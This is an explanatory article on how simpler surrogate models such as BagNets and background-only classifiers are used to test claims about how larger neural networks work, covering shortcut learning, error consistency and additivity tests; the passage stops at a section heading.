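# What a simpler model's equal performance reveals about how the original model works

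## How a simpler model is used to argue about a larger one

A surrogate model is a simpler or more restricted model that researchers compare with a larger one, the original model, to learn how the original works. Nobody writes the rules of a large neural network by hand. Training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and a researcher who reads them all still does not know what steps the network takes from a photograph to the label "cow". Researchers therefore propose accounts of how a network works, such as that an image classifier relies on an object's overall shape or that a language model contains something like a map of the world. One common way to challenge such an account is to build a surrogate that cannot work in the proposed way and show that it performs about as well as the original.

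In a hypothetical task of sorting pictures into cows and camels, 90 of every 100 pictures show a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and the other ten show the reverse. A model that receives only the background can reach 90% accuracy by outputting "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. A second model that responds to the animal, but fails on ten pictures where the animal is blurry or distant, also reaches 90%. The two models can't be distinguished by their scores, even though the first would label an empty meadow "cow".

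Real classifiers pick up associations of this kind. The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), in which a recognition system labelled cows correctly on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule such as "grass means cow" a shortcut, because it scores well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

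Real backgrounds are less informative than the invented ones, though. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on backgrounds alone, and these reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on nine classes. Guessing gives 11%, and most of the ordinary classifiers in the same study scored above 95% on the full pictures. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) gave ordinary image classifiers backgrounds without objects. Six representative models still output the right label, out of about a thousand, 13.3% of the time on average. When the same models were given the object without its natural background, their accuracy fell by only 12 to 16 percentage points. A background-only model of real photographs would therefore score well below the original, unlike the one in the toy case.

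### The terms of the comparison

A model's mechanism is the steps and internal features by which it gets from input to output. Different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put any list in the same order by different steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six solutions to one task as Transformers, the network design behind most language models. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sort the list and check it against the sequence 1 to 10. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers drawn from ten values with no duplicate must include every value. Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants of each solution, with different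 weights and architectures. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy does not show whether a network sorts the list or looks for duplicates.

Two models show a performance match when they score about equally on the same task, even if their individual answers differ. Fidelity is how often or how closely the surrogate gives the same outputs as the original, whether those outputs are right or wrong. A performance match and high fidelity can each occur without the other. The background model and the animal model match in performance but err on different pictures. Conversely, in *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear model to a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. This surrogate followed the network closely but predicted the actual costs less well than a linear model trained directly on them.

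Researchers also use three other terms when they compare models. A network's logits are the raw scores it computes for the possible outputs before a standard formula turns them into probabilities. For example, logits of 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel" become probabilities of 88% and 12%. Its activations are the values its internal units take when it processes a particular input, so they change from picture to picture while the weights stay fixed. The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples come, including how often things such as cows and grass occur together.

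Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated why the distinction matters with a small network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures equally well, so testing on similar pictures could not have revealed which one the network used. For the same reason, when a simpler model matches the original's performance on the training distribution, the match does not show that the two models use the same features.

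### Three ways to make a surrogate

Some surrogates are new models that researchers train on the same task as the original, under a restriction. Examples include the background-only model and the BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019), which classify an image from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. In work on language, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) compares language models with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context and are learned from which words occur near one another. The original plays no part in training these surrogates, so if the two behave alike, the similarity comes from the task, the data or any design they share.

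A fitted surrogate, by contrast, learns from the original's outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes replacing the true labels in a dataset with the outputs of a "teacher" model, then training a readable model on the relabeled data, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a linear formula with few terms. In the cow case, the training labels would be the animal model's own outputs, including its mistakes on blurry pictures. Most such surrogates only have to agree with the teacher on a finite set of inputs, so they can still differ from it elsewhere. The survey contrasts this with a much stricter standard, under which surrogate and teacher must give the same output for every input in the domain.

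The remaining method starts from the trained original and simplifies its internals. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with small Transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. They simplified attention, the step in which a Transformer sets how much weight to give each earlier position in the text. In one version they kept only the few directions along which the activations feeding that step varied most. In another they grouped those activations into clusters and replaced each one with its cluster's centre. In a third they put all the weight on the single highest-scoring position. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so each simplified copy kept most of the original's machinery. They then measured how often each copy made the same prediction as the original.

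How a simpler model was built affects which measure researchers report and what a high value means. They usually compare separately trained surrogates with the original by score, and fitted surrogates and simplified copies by fidelity. Fitting aims directly at fidelity, so high fidelity on the inputs used for the fit is partly a result of the procedure. It would be more surprising if a separately trained model gave the same answers as the original, including its mistakes.

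### Four claims that a match bears on

Let X be some proposed mechanism, such as recognising the animal by its shape. In arguments about the original, researchers bring a performance match to bear on four claims:

1. The task requires X.
2. The original's success at the task is evidence that it has X.
3. The original uses X.
4. The original works as the surrogate does.

They offer the match as an objection to claims 1 to 3 and as support for claim 4. The claim "The task requires X" is about every possible model, including ones that nobody has built. "The original's success is evidence that it has X" is about what a score is evidence for, and someone could reject it but still believe, on other grounds, that the original has X. The original could also have X without using it, since a network might compute a feature that has no effect on its output. The claim that the original works as the surrogate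 does goes furthest, because it replaces X with a particular mechanism.

All four come up around an experiment by Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Each image showed a line made of several straight segments, which either formed a closed figure or stayed open, among shorter distracting lines. Psychologists believe that people solve such tasks by contour integration, joining up pieces of a line across the whole image. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 99.95% accuracy after training on the task. Funke and colleagues note that it is tempting to conclude from this that the network had learned what a closed line is and perhaps joins up contours much as people do. They then trained a BagNet that could use only patches 33 pixels wide from images 256 pixels wide, and it reached close to 90% accuracy.

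The BagNet's result bears on whether the task requires contour integration and on what the ResNet's 99.95% was evidence of. It also raises the possibility that the ResNet does not use contour integration at all. The ResNet may instead rely on the same local cue as the BagNet, a short segment with a loose end, which indicated an open line in the training pictures. Funke and colleagues treated whether it does so as a separate question that needed its own test. Brendel and Bethge had been bolder about image classification in general, taking the similarities between BagNets and standard networks to suggest that the standard ones had improved on older methods mostly by better tuning "rather than by qualitatively different decision strategies".

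Every argument of this form also assumes that the surrogate actually lacks X. That assumption can fail in small ways. If a cow is cut out of a photograph along its outline and the gap is filled with black, a cow-shaped hole remains, and a model could still learn shape from it. Xiao and colleagues made one set of background pictures this way. In two other sets, they hid the outline by covering the whole rectangle around the object, in one set with black and in the other with tiles of the surrounding background.

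### Equal accuracy and shared answers

Equal scores don't show that two models give the same answers. The cow and camel models, for example, might each make ten errors on a test of 100 pictures. If they err on the same ten pictures, they agree on all 100, because with only two possible outputs they must give the same wrong answer. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20 pictures and agree on 80. Two models that are both 90% accurate can therefore agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of the pictures.

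Within that range, 82% is the agreement expected if the two models' errors are unrelated. When each model errs on a tenth of the pictures, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The expected agreement rises with accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 99% accurate agree on about 98% of cases, while two that are right half the time agree on 50%. A report that a surrogate "agrees with the original on 82% of inputs" may therefore add nothing to the two accuracy scores. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, likewise finds that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

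Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a correction that they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement from the social sciences, to the record of which answers were right and which were wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For accuracies p and q it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or 0.82 here. Suppose the background model and the animal model share seven of their ten errors. Each then misclassifies three pictures that the other gets right, so they agree on 94 of 100, and κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

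| Errors in common (of 10 each) | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 7 | 94% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret κ. It treats the second model's results as if they were copied from the first model's, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and drawn at random, with the same accuracy, on the rest. When the two models are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied, so copying about two-thirds of the results would produce a κ of 0.67.

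Measured values of κ vary widely. Among the image classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues tested for *Beyond accuracy*, the highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between a ResNet-50 and people. Newer vision models come closer to people on another set of altered images, for which *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45.

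Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, which matters for surrogates because they are often somewhat less accurate than the original. If the original is 90% accurate and the surrogate 70%, they can agree on at most 80% of cases. Expected agreement is 66%, so κ cannot exceed 0.41 even if the surrogate gets wrong every input that the original gets wrong. κ is zero if only one model makes errors and undefined if neither does. Estimates of κ are also noisy; in simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 test items.

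With more than two possible outputs, another problem is that error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, for example when one model labels a cow a camel and the other labels it a horse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called CAPA that compares the answers themselves, weighted by the probabilities the models assign to them.

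Two models sharing more errors than independent models would is weak evidence that they work the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across different developers. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since a misleading question can lead models with different mechanisms to the same wrong answer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

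Finer measures of fidelity run into the same difficulty. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models with public weights can stand in for ones without. They put yes-or-no questions about short passages to eleven models and compared log-odds, the difference between the logits for the two answers. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the log-odds of one model accounted for 66% of the variation in the other's. Among questions with the same correct answer, the figure fell to 42% for one answer and 35% for the other, so much of the apparent fidelity was agreement on the right answer. The researchers also deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time and measured how far each deletion moved the log-odds. Across all pairs of models, the median shared variation was 72% for the log-odds but 45% for the effects of the deletions, so models that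 gave similar answers often differed in which sentences those answers depended on.

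## BagNets: classifying images from small patches

A BagNet is an image classifier that scores many small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores. Brendel and Bethge designed it to let people trace its decisions to particular parts of a picture. They compared it with standard networks, which can also use relations between distant parts, such as the position of a bicycle's wheels relative to its frame. The BagNet is the surrogate model, the standard networks are the originals, and the disputed mechanism is the use of relations between distant parts.

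All the models in the comparison learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers report two scores on a further 50,000 test photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model scores the correct class highest. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

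### Bag-of-features classifiers

A program can often tell a recipe from a football report by counting the words and ignoring their order. Bag-of-features classifiers, which were among the most successful image classifiers before deep networks, apply the same idea to images. The "words" are groups of similar-looking image patches, and the classifier receives only a record of how often each one occurs (O'Hara and Draper, 2011, *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval*).

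Csurka, Dance and colleagues described an early version in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004). Their program finds distinctive points in each training picture and describes the area around each point with 128 numbers, which record how brightness changes in different directions. It then groups a sample of these descriptions into 1,000 clusters, each of which is one visual word. For a new picture, the program assigns every point to the nearest cluster, counts the points in each cluster and passes the 1,000 counts to an ordinary statistical classifier. The clusters need not correspond to anything with a name, such as an eye or a car wheel.

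Csurka and colleagues tested the method on 1,776 pictures in seven classes. With the simpler of their two classifiers, it recognised 80% of the trees and 76% of the faces but only 44% of the buildings, and it labelled 19% of the buildings as books. The method counts the patches of each kind but doesn't record where they were. A picture of a bicycle with six patches of spokes and four of tyre would get the same label if those ten patches were rearranged.

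O'Hara and Draper found it "perhaps surprising" that a method without spatial information could match or exceed the best alternatives of its time. Some researchers restored a little of this information. A spatial pyramid, for example, keeps separate counts for each quarter of the picture and for each sixteenth. Brendel and Bethge report that bag-of-features models and their extensions reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

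### How a BagNet works

BagNets keep the orderless sum of local evidence but learn the local features by training a deep network. They are based on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that does most of its spatial processing in 3×3 convolutions. A 3×3 convolution computes each new value from a position and its eight neighbours, so each added layer widens the part of the image that a unit depends on. This part is a square 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. The network also reduces the resolution at several stages, which makes the square grow faster, and the units at the top of a ResNet-50 can draw on most or all of the picture.

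A 1×1 convolution combines only the features at a single position. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, so the square of pixels that each unit depends on stops growing early. In their three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, each top unit depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the area. The network runs on the whole picture, and the restriction on its top units has the same effect as splitting the picture into patches beforehand, as Brendel and Bethge explain in *bag of local features models*, the page that accompanies their code.

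The network turns a picture into a prediction in four steps:

1. It computes 2,048 features for each patch.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns those features into a score for each of the 1,000 classes.
3. For each class, the network averages the scores over all patches. The average is the class's logit.
4. The standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

In symbols, if eᵢ is the score that patch i receives for a class and there are N patches, the logit for that class is

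ℓ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

Suppose a picture had only four patches, with scores of 6, 5, −1 and 2 for "bicycle". The logit would be their average, 12/4 = 3. Rearranging the patches would not change it. Relations between distant patches cannot affect it either, because each score depends on one patch alone. If the patch with a score of 6 shows a wheel, it contributes 6 whether the rest of the picture shows a frame and a saddle or an empty road. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one.

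A BagNet's output is invariant to the arrangement of its patches, which overlap. Cutting a photograph into tiles and rearranging them creates new patches along the seams, and these can change the output. Arrangement also matters inside a patch, where the network can combine pixels as freely as any other deep network. A 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak, and a BagNet can respond to its shape, but it cannot use spatial relations over longer distances.

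Like BagNets, an ordinary ResNet-50 ends by averaging over positions and applying a linear classifier. The two models differ mainly in how much of the image feeds into each top unit, which makes the comparison unusually clean. BagNets are simpler only in how they combine evidence. They process about 155 images per second, against 570 for ResNet-50, because they reduce the resolution less from layer to layer.

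### Which patches carry the evidence

Because the logit is an average of patch scores, the scores map exactly how much each part of a picture contributed to each class. Djoumessi et al., who work on medical images, count BagNets among the models that are interpretable by design. They contrast such models with saliency maps, which researchers compute after training and often explain a network's decisions inaccurately.

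Brendel and Bethge used the maps to find the patches with the highest scores for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, since people in the training pictures tend to hold the fish up. Typewriter keys also counted as evidence for handheld computers, and because the BagNets identified book jackets by their text, they confused book jackets with T-shirts and websites. In one picture of a cleaver, the green edges of sliced cucumber resembled an apple, and both BagNet-33 and VGG-16, a standard network with 16 layers, labelled the picture "granny smith". The BagNets mostly ignored backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer, so their reliance on patches differs from the reliance on scenery in the cow and camel example.

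The exact size of the patch scores matters little. Brendel and Bethge replaced each score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the unmodified model's. The modified model is close to an old bag-of-features classifier, since it only counts the patches whose score for each class exceeds the threshold.

### How close the scores are

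BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% and BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The table compares these results with the accuracies of three standard networks, as listed in *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library PyTorch. AlexNet made deep learning prominent by winning the 2012 ImageNet competition. The top-1 figures for the BagNets come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a study of pictures whose pieces can be arranged to form either of two different objects.

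| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 92.9% |

On top-5 accuracy, BagNet-33 is 2.8 percentage points behind VGG-16 and 5.3 behind ResNet-50. The gap with ResNet-50 is roughly 2,600 of the 50,000 test pictures, and BagNet-33 makes about 1.7 times as many errors. On top-1 accuracy, the gaps are 10.3 and 14.8 points. BagNet-9, which uses 9-pixel patches, reaches 41.4%. ResNet-50 has since reached 80.9% top-1 with a newer training recipe, but this wider gap can't be attributed to patch size alone, because the BagNets were trained with older methods.

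The gap between BagNet-33 and other networks looks rather different in top-1 and top-5 accuracy, perhaps partly because of how the researchers ran the tests. PyTorch also lists a small network, MobileNet-V3-Small, with almost the same top-5 accuracy as BagNet-33 (87.4%) but a higher top-1 accuracy (67.7%). Either BagNet-33 is unusually likely to rank the right class second to fifth, or the later study prepared the pictures in a way that lowered its score. The top-1 gaps in the table are therefore approximate.

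Even so, BagNet-33 shows that a model can reach 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet without relating parts of a picture more than 33 pixels apart. That score therefore doesn't require a grasp of an object's overall layout, though a score of 92.9% might. Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets as a lower bound on the accuracy achievable at each patch size.

The remaining 5.3-point gap does not measure the share of pictures on which ResNet-50 uses long-range relations. ResNet-50 could use the overall layout on every picture, including the many that local evidence would be enough to classify. Some of the gap could also be unrelated to distance. A 1×1 convolution has a ninth as many weights as a 3×3 convolution with the same number of features, so BagNets also have less capacity to learn. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) tested this explanation in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals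 the capacity of convolutional neural networks* by widening their own small-patch networks until these had as many weights as a network whose top units covered the whole picture. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of the unrestricted network, so the lack of weights explained only a small part of the shortfall in their networks.

### Beyond accuracy: outputs, textures, errors and masks

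Brendel and Bethge also compared BagNets with standard networks in several other ways, starting with their logits. The correlation between the BagNets' logits and those of VGG-16 was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. A correlation of 0.88 means that a straight-line fit from one model's logits accounts for about 77% of the variation in the other's. Some of this is agreement on the right answer, and the correlation rises with the BagNets' accuracy. Brendel and Bethge call it only "a first hint", since comparing outputs does not show how the networks produce them.

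A test on scrambled images gives more direct evidence of how VGG-16 works. Rearranging the patches in an image would not change a BagNet's output, so the researchers tested whether the same was true of VGG-16. They used a method that turns a photograph into a texture. It records how strongly pairs of features occur together in each of several layers of a network, summed over all positions, and then adjusts a new image until its record matches. The new image has much of the same local material in a different layout. VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on the texturised ones, which people find much harder to recognise.

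Brendel and Bethge conclude that VGG-16 relies on statistics of local features rather than on global shape. The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that VGG-16 can classify most images without their original layout. But its error rate doubled, from 9.9% to 20.6%, so the layout, or something else that the method destroys, mattered for about a tenth of the images. Units in the higher layers of VGG-16 also depend on regions much wider than 33 pixels, and an image that reproduces their statistics may preserve sizeable pieces of an object. The result is therefore consistent with a model that uses fairly large parts and ignores their arrangement, as well as with one that uses only small patches. The test also covers only one kind of network, because the method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets.

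The models' errors were also similar, at least class by class. Brendel and Bethge plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy on each ImageNet class against that of standard networks and found the pattern "fairly consistent". For comparison, they made the same plot for VGG-11 and VGG-16, two networks from the same family. A class-by-class match is weaker evidence than high error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues measure picture by picture, because two models can fail on different pictures within a class. Some classes are also harder for almost any classifier, whatever its mechanism.

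Next, Brendel and Bethge tested whether the same parts of a picture matter to both kinds of model. They used a BagNet's patch scores to rank squares of the picture, each 8 pixels wide, and masked the highest-ranked ones. They then measured how much probability a standard network still gave to the class it had originally favoured. If the BagNet's scores pick out parts that the standard network also relies on, this probability should fall quickly. For comparison, they also ranked the squares with four attribution methods, which estimate the importance of each part from the internals of the standard network. The table gives the average probability left after masking 100 squares, about an eighth of the picture, for the BagNets and for DeepLIFT, the most effective of the four methods. Lower values mean that the ranking found squares that matter more to the standard network.

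| Network tested | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The BagNets located the important squares better than DeepLIFT did, except for BagNet-33 on VGG-16. They did so without access to the tested network, even though a separately trained model could easily depend on other parts of the picture. BagNet-17 did best throughout, although BagNet-33 is more accurate and its logits are closer to those of VGG-16. This may be because BagNet-17's finer maps suit masks only 8 pixels wide.

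But two models can depend on the same part for different reasons. Masking a bicycle's front wheel would lower a BagNet's accuracy because it removes patches of spokes and tyre. It would also lower the accuracy of a model that recognises bicycles by a wheel on each side of a frame. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to test whether the effect of masking one part depends on what else is in the picture.

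### The additivity test

Brendel and Bethge's last test measures exactly this. Let x be a picture, ℓ(x) the logit for one class, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on changes to separate parts of the picture, such as masks over two wheels. For a BagNet with patches q pixels wide, the following equation holds whenever the changes are more than q pixels apart:

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

The left side is the drop in the logit from making all the changes at once. The right side adds up the drops from making each change alone. They are equal because the logit is an average of patch scores. Masking the front or rear wheel changes only the scores of patches that overlap that wheel. When the wheels are far enough apart, no patch overlaps both, so neither mask changes the effect of the other.

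Suppose that the logit for "bicycle" is 10.0. Masking the front wheel lowers it to 8.0, a loss of 2.0, and masking the rear wheel lowers it to 8.5, a loss of 1.5. With both wheels masked, a BagNet must lose exactly 3.5 and end at 6.5. Any other loss shows an interaction between the two parts, and its direction gives a clue to the kind of interaction:

- A loss of 2.5 would fit a network in which 1.0 of the evidence depends on both wheels being present. Masking either wheel removes that evidence, so the separate losses count it twice, but masking both removes it only once.
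- A loss of 4.5 would fit a network in which 1.0 of the evidence requires at least one wheel. That evidence survives either mask alone and disappears when both wheels are covered.

The equation holds for logits but not for probabilities, even in a BagNet. Suppose there are two classes, the logit for "bicycle" is 3.5 higher than the other, and masking affects only the "bicycle" logit. The probability of "bicycle" is then 97%. Masking the front wheel lowers it by 15 points, masking the rear wheel lowers it by 9, and masking both lowers it by 47. The separate losses add up to only 24 points because the formula that converts logits to probabilities is not linear. A researcher who ran the test on probabilities would therefore find interactions that the network doesn't have.

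Brendel and Bethge divided each picture into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, masking about a quarter of the picture. They masked these squares both all together and one at a time, and computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation. They repeated this with squares of different sizes, which also changed the distance between the masks. In VGG-16 they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

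A high correlation between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses doesn't show that the two are equal. If the joint loss were always half the sum, say 1, 2 and 3 for sums of 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be perfect even though every picture showed an interaction. A low correlation rules out additivity, so the test is better at detecting interactions than at excluding them. An additive network can also be sensitive to where the parts are. It could give a wheel more weight at the bottom of the picture than at the top, and it would then pass the masking test but fail on scrambled pictures.

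### From similar behaviour to a shared strategy

The accuracies support part of Brendel and Bethge's suggestion that deep networks improved on older classifiers mostly through better tuning. The best older bag-of-features methods reached 75% top-5 accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 92.9%, a gap of 17.9 points. BagNet-33 covers 12.6 of those points, or about 70%, without any long-range relations. Better local features could therefore have produced most of the improvement, but we can't tell from BagNet-33's score whether ResNet-50's own mechanism works that way.

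Brendel and Bethge's evidence that standard ImageNet networks work like bag-of-features models is strongest for VGG-16 and weaker for later networks. ResNets and DenseNets showed more interaction between distant parts of an image, and masking small squares affected them less. Brendel and Bethge take this to mean that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships, and they suggest that this is why the texture method fails on them. They accordingly state their claim more cautiously in the discussion than in the paper's summary, writing that many networks trained on ImageNet follow "at least in part" a strategy like that of a bag-of-features model.

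They also argued that ImageNet alone cannot force a network to learn how the parts of objects fit together, because local features are enough to do well on it. This might explain why networks trained on photographs fail on cartoons, which lack the familiar textures of fur or typewriter keys. The BagNets are good evidence for the claim about ImageNet. But a network can learn something that its task does not strictly require, particularly if that helps it gain the last few points of accuracy.

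Farahat and colleagues tested whether networks merely pool local evidence. They trained a network on small image patches, froze it, and passed its patch features to a second network that could combine them across the whole picture. If only local evidence matters, the second network should improve accuracy very little, and shuffling the features' positions should make no difference.

On sketches, which have outlines but no surface texture, the second network improved accuracy a great deal when the patches were small. On ImageNet and a collection of animal photographs, the improvement was relatively small, much as Brendel and Bethge would expect. That smaller improvement still depended on how the features were arranged, because it disappeared on both sets of photographs when Farahat and colleagues trained the second network on features in shuffled positions. They found that the useful combinations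 of features were of intermediate size, and saw no sign that the networks put together the global shape of an object.

The ImageNet averages also don't show how much the results varied between classes. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained the second network on features in their normal positions and shuffled them only during testing. With patches 11 pixels wide, some classes kept 91% of their original score and others only 5%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most.

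Farahat and colleagues then compared the activations of the 11-pixel network with those of a standard-style network whose top units covered the whole picture, measuring which pictures each network represented as similar to one another. The two networks resembled each other less on the classes that were sensitive to shuffling than on the others. A small-patch surrogate may therefore be a fair guide to how a standard network recognises a zebra but a poor one for a water tower.

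## Where restricted and standard vision models part ways

We can't tell from ImageNet scores whether ResNet-50 works like BagNet-33. A diagnostic test is more informative because it uses inputs for which two candidate mechanisms would produce different outputs. If one mechanism adds up evidence from small patches, suitable inputs are images whose local details are missing, misleading or the same for every class. Since 2018, several groups have made such images and tested standard networks on them, often alongside BagNets.

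### Closed and open contours

In the contour experiment by Funke and colleagues, models had to tell closed lines from open ones. Each image had a main line of three to nine segments, surrounded by 10 to 25 distracting lines, or flankers, with one or two segments between 32 and 64 pixels long. The researchers drew the images in nearly identical pairs, with the same flankers but a closed main line in one image and an open one in the other, to minimize other differences between the two classes.

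People saw an image with an open contour and one with a closed contour in succession, for a tenth of a second each, and picked the closed one 88.4% of the time. The ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet and then on 14,000 contour images, and it classified images one at a time. Because the tasks and time limits differed, its 99.95% accuracy doesn't show that it recognizes closed contours better than people do.

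Funke and colleagues tested the ResNet on 15 altered versions of the images without retraining it. It stayed accurate when the main line had more segments or when there were no flankers, but its accuracy fell to roughly chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. People still scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. The researchers adjusted the network's decision threshold for each version, so a misplaced threshold doesn't explain its failures. The network's method evidently depended on how the training lines looked, although Funke and colleagues caution that failing on unfamiliar images does not prove that it lacks the concept of a closed line.

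The BagNet-33's score of close to 90% shows that a model can do well on these images without following a line around the picture. The patch scores revealed that the BagNet used a cue the researchers' precautions had not removed, a short segment with a loose end. Flankers have loose ends too, but their segments were all fairly long, so a short segment with a loose end usually meant a gap in the main line.

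In one altered version, flankers with two segments had one long and one short segment instead of two equal ones, so short segments with loose ends appeared around closed lines as well as open ones. BagNet-33 failed on these images, while ResNet-50 still did well. If the ResNet had depended heavily on the BagNet's cue, it should have failed too.

The BagNet's accuracy showed that the task did not need global contour integration, but only the test with altered flankers could show that the ResNet did not rely on the BagNet's shortcut. There was a hint of this difference in the original scores, since the BagNet's error rate of about 10% was some 200 times the ResNet's 0.05%.

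It is unclear what the ResNet did instead. It may have joined up lines over some distance or used another local cue that the short segments left intact. Patch size may also not be the only reason the two networks diverged, because their training differed. The ResNet went through its 14,000 images ten times, while the BagNet trained for much longer and received newly drawn images throughout.

### Same-different problems and feedback

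Funke and colleagues used similar reasoning to test a claim about human vision. In each of the 23 problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a hidden rule sorts drawings of simple shapes into two classes. Some rules concern how the shapes are positioned, and others whether two shapes are the same. In 2018 Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre found that networks of up to six layers learned the spatial rules well but did poorly on the same-different ones. A version with a form of attention did not have this weakness. Kim and colleagues concluded that feedback mechanisms like those in human vision, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, are probably important for such reasoning.

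Information passes through ResNet-50's layers in one direction only, with no feedback. Funke and colleagues trained one on each of the 23 problems with 28,000 images, far fewer than the million in the earlier study, and accuracy exceeded 90% on every problem. The same-different rules were still harder to learn. Accuracy on them fell more than on the other problems when the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 images, or when they started from random weights instead of a network trained on ImageNet. Funke and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because people come to such problems with a lifetime of visual experience and might also find same-different rules harder to learn from scratch.

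The result is good evidence that these problems don't require feedback. People may still use feedback to solve them, just as the contour ResNet did not use the BagNet's cue. The two designs are also less distinct than they sound, because any network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a longer network without it, with one stage for each step. A 50-layer network might therefore do something similar to a feedback loop across its layers. And because the same program produced the training and test drawings, high accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut like the BagNet's.

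### Pictures made from the same pieces

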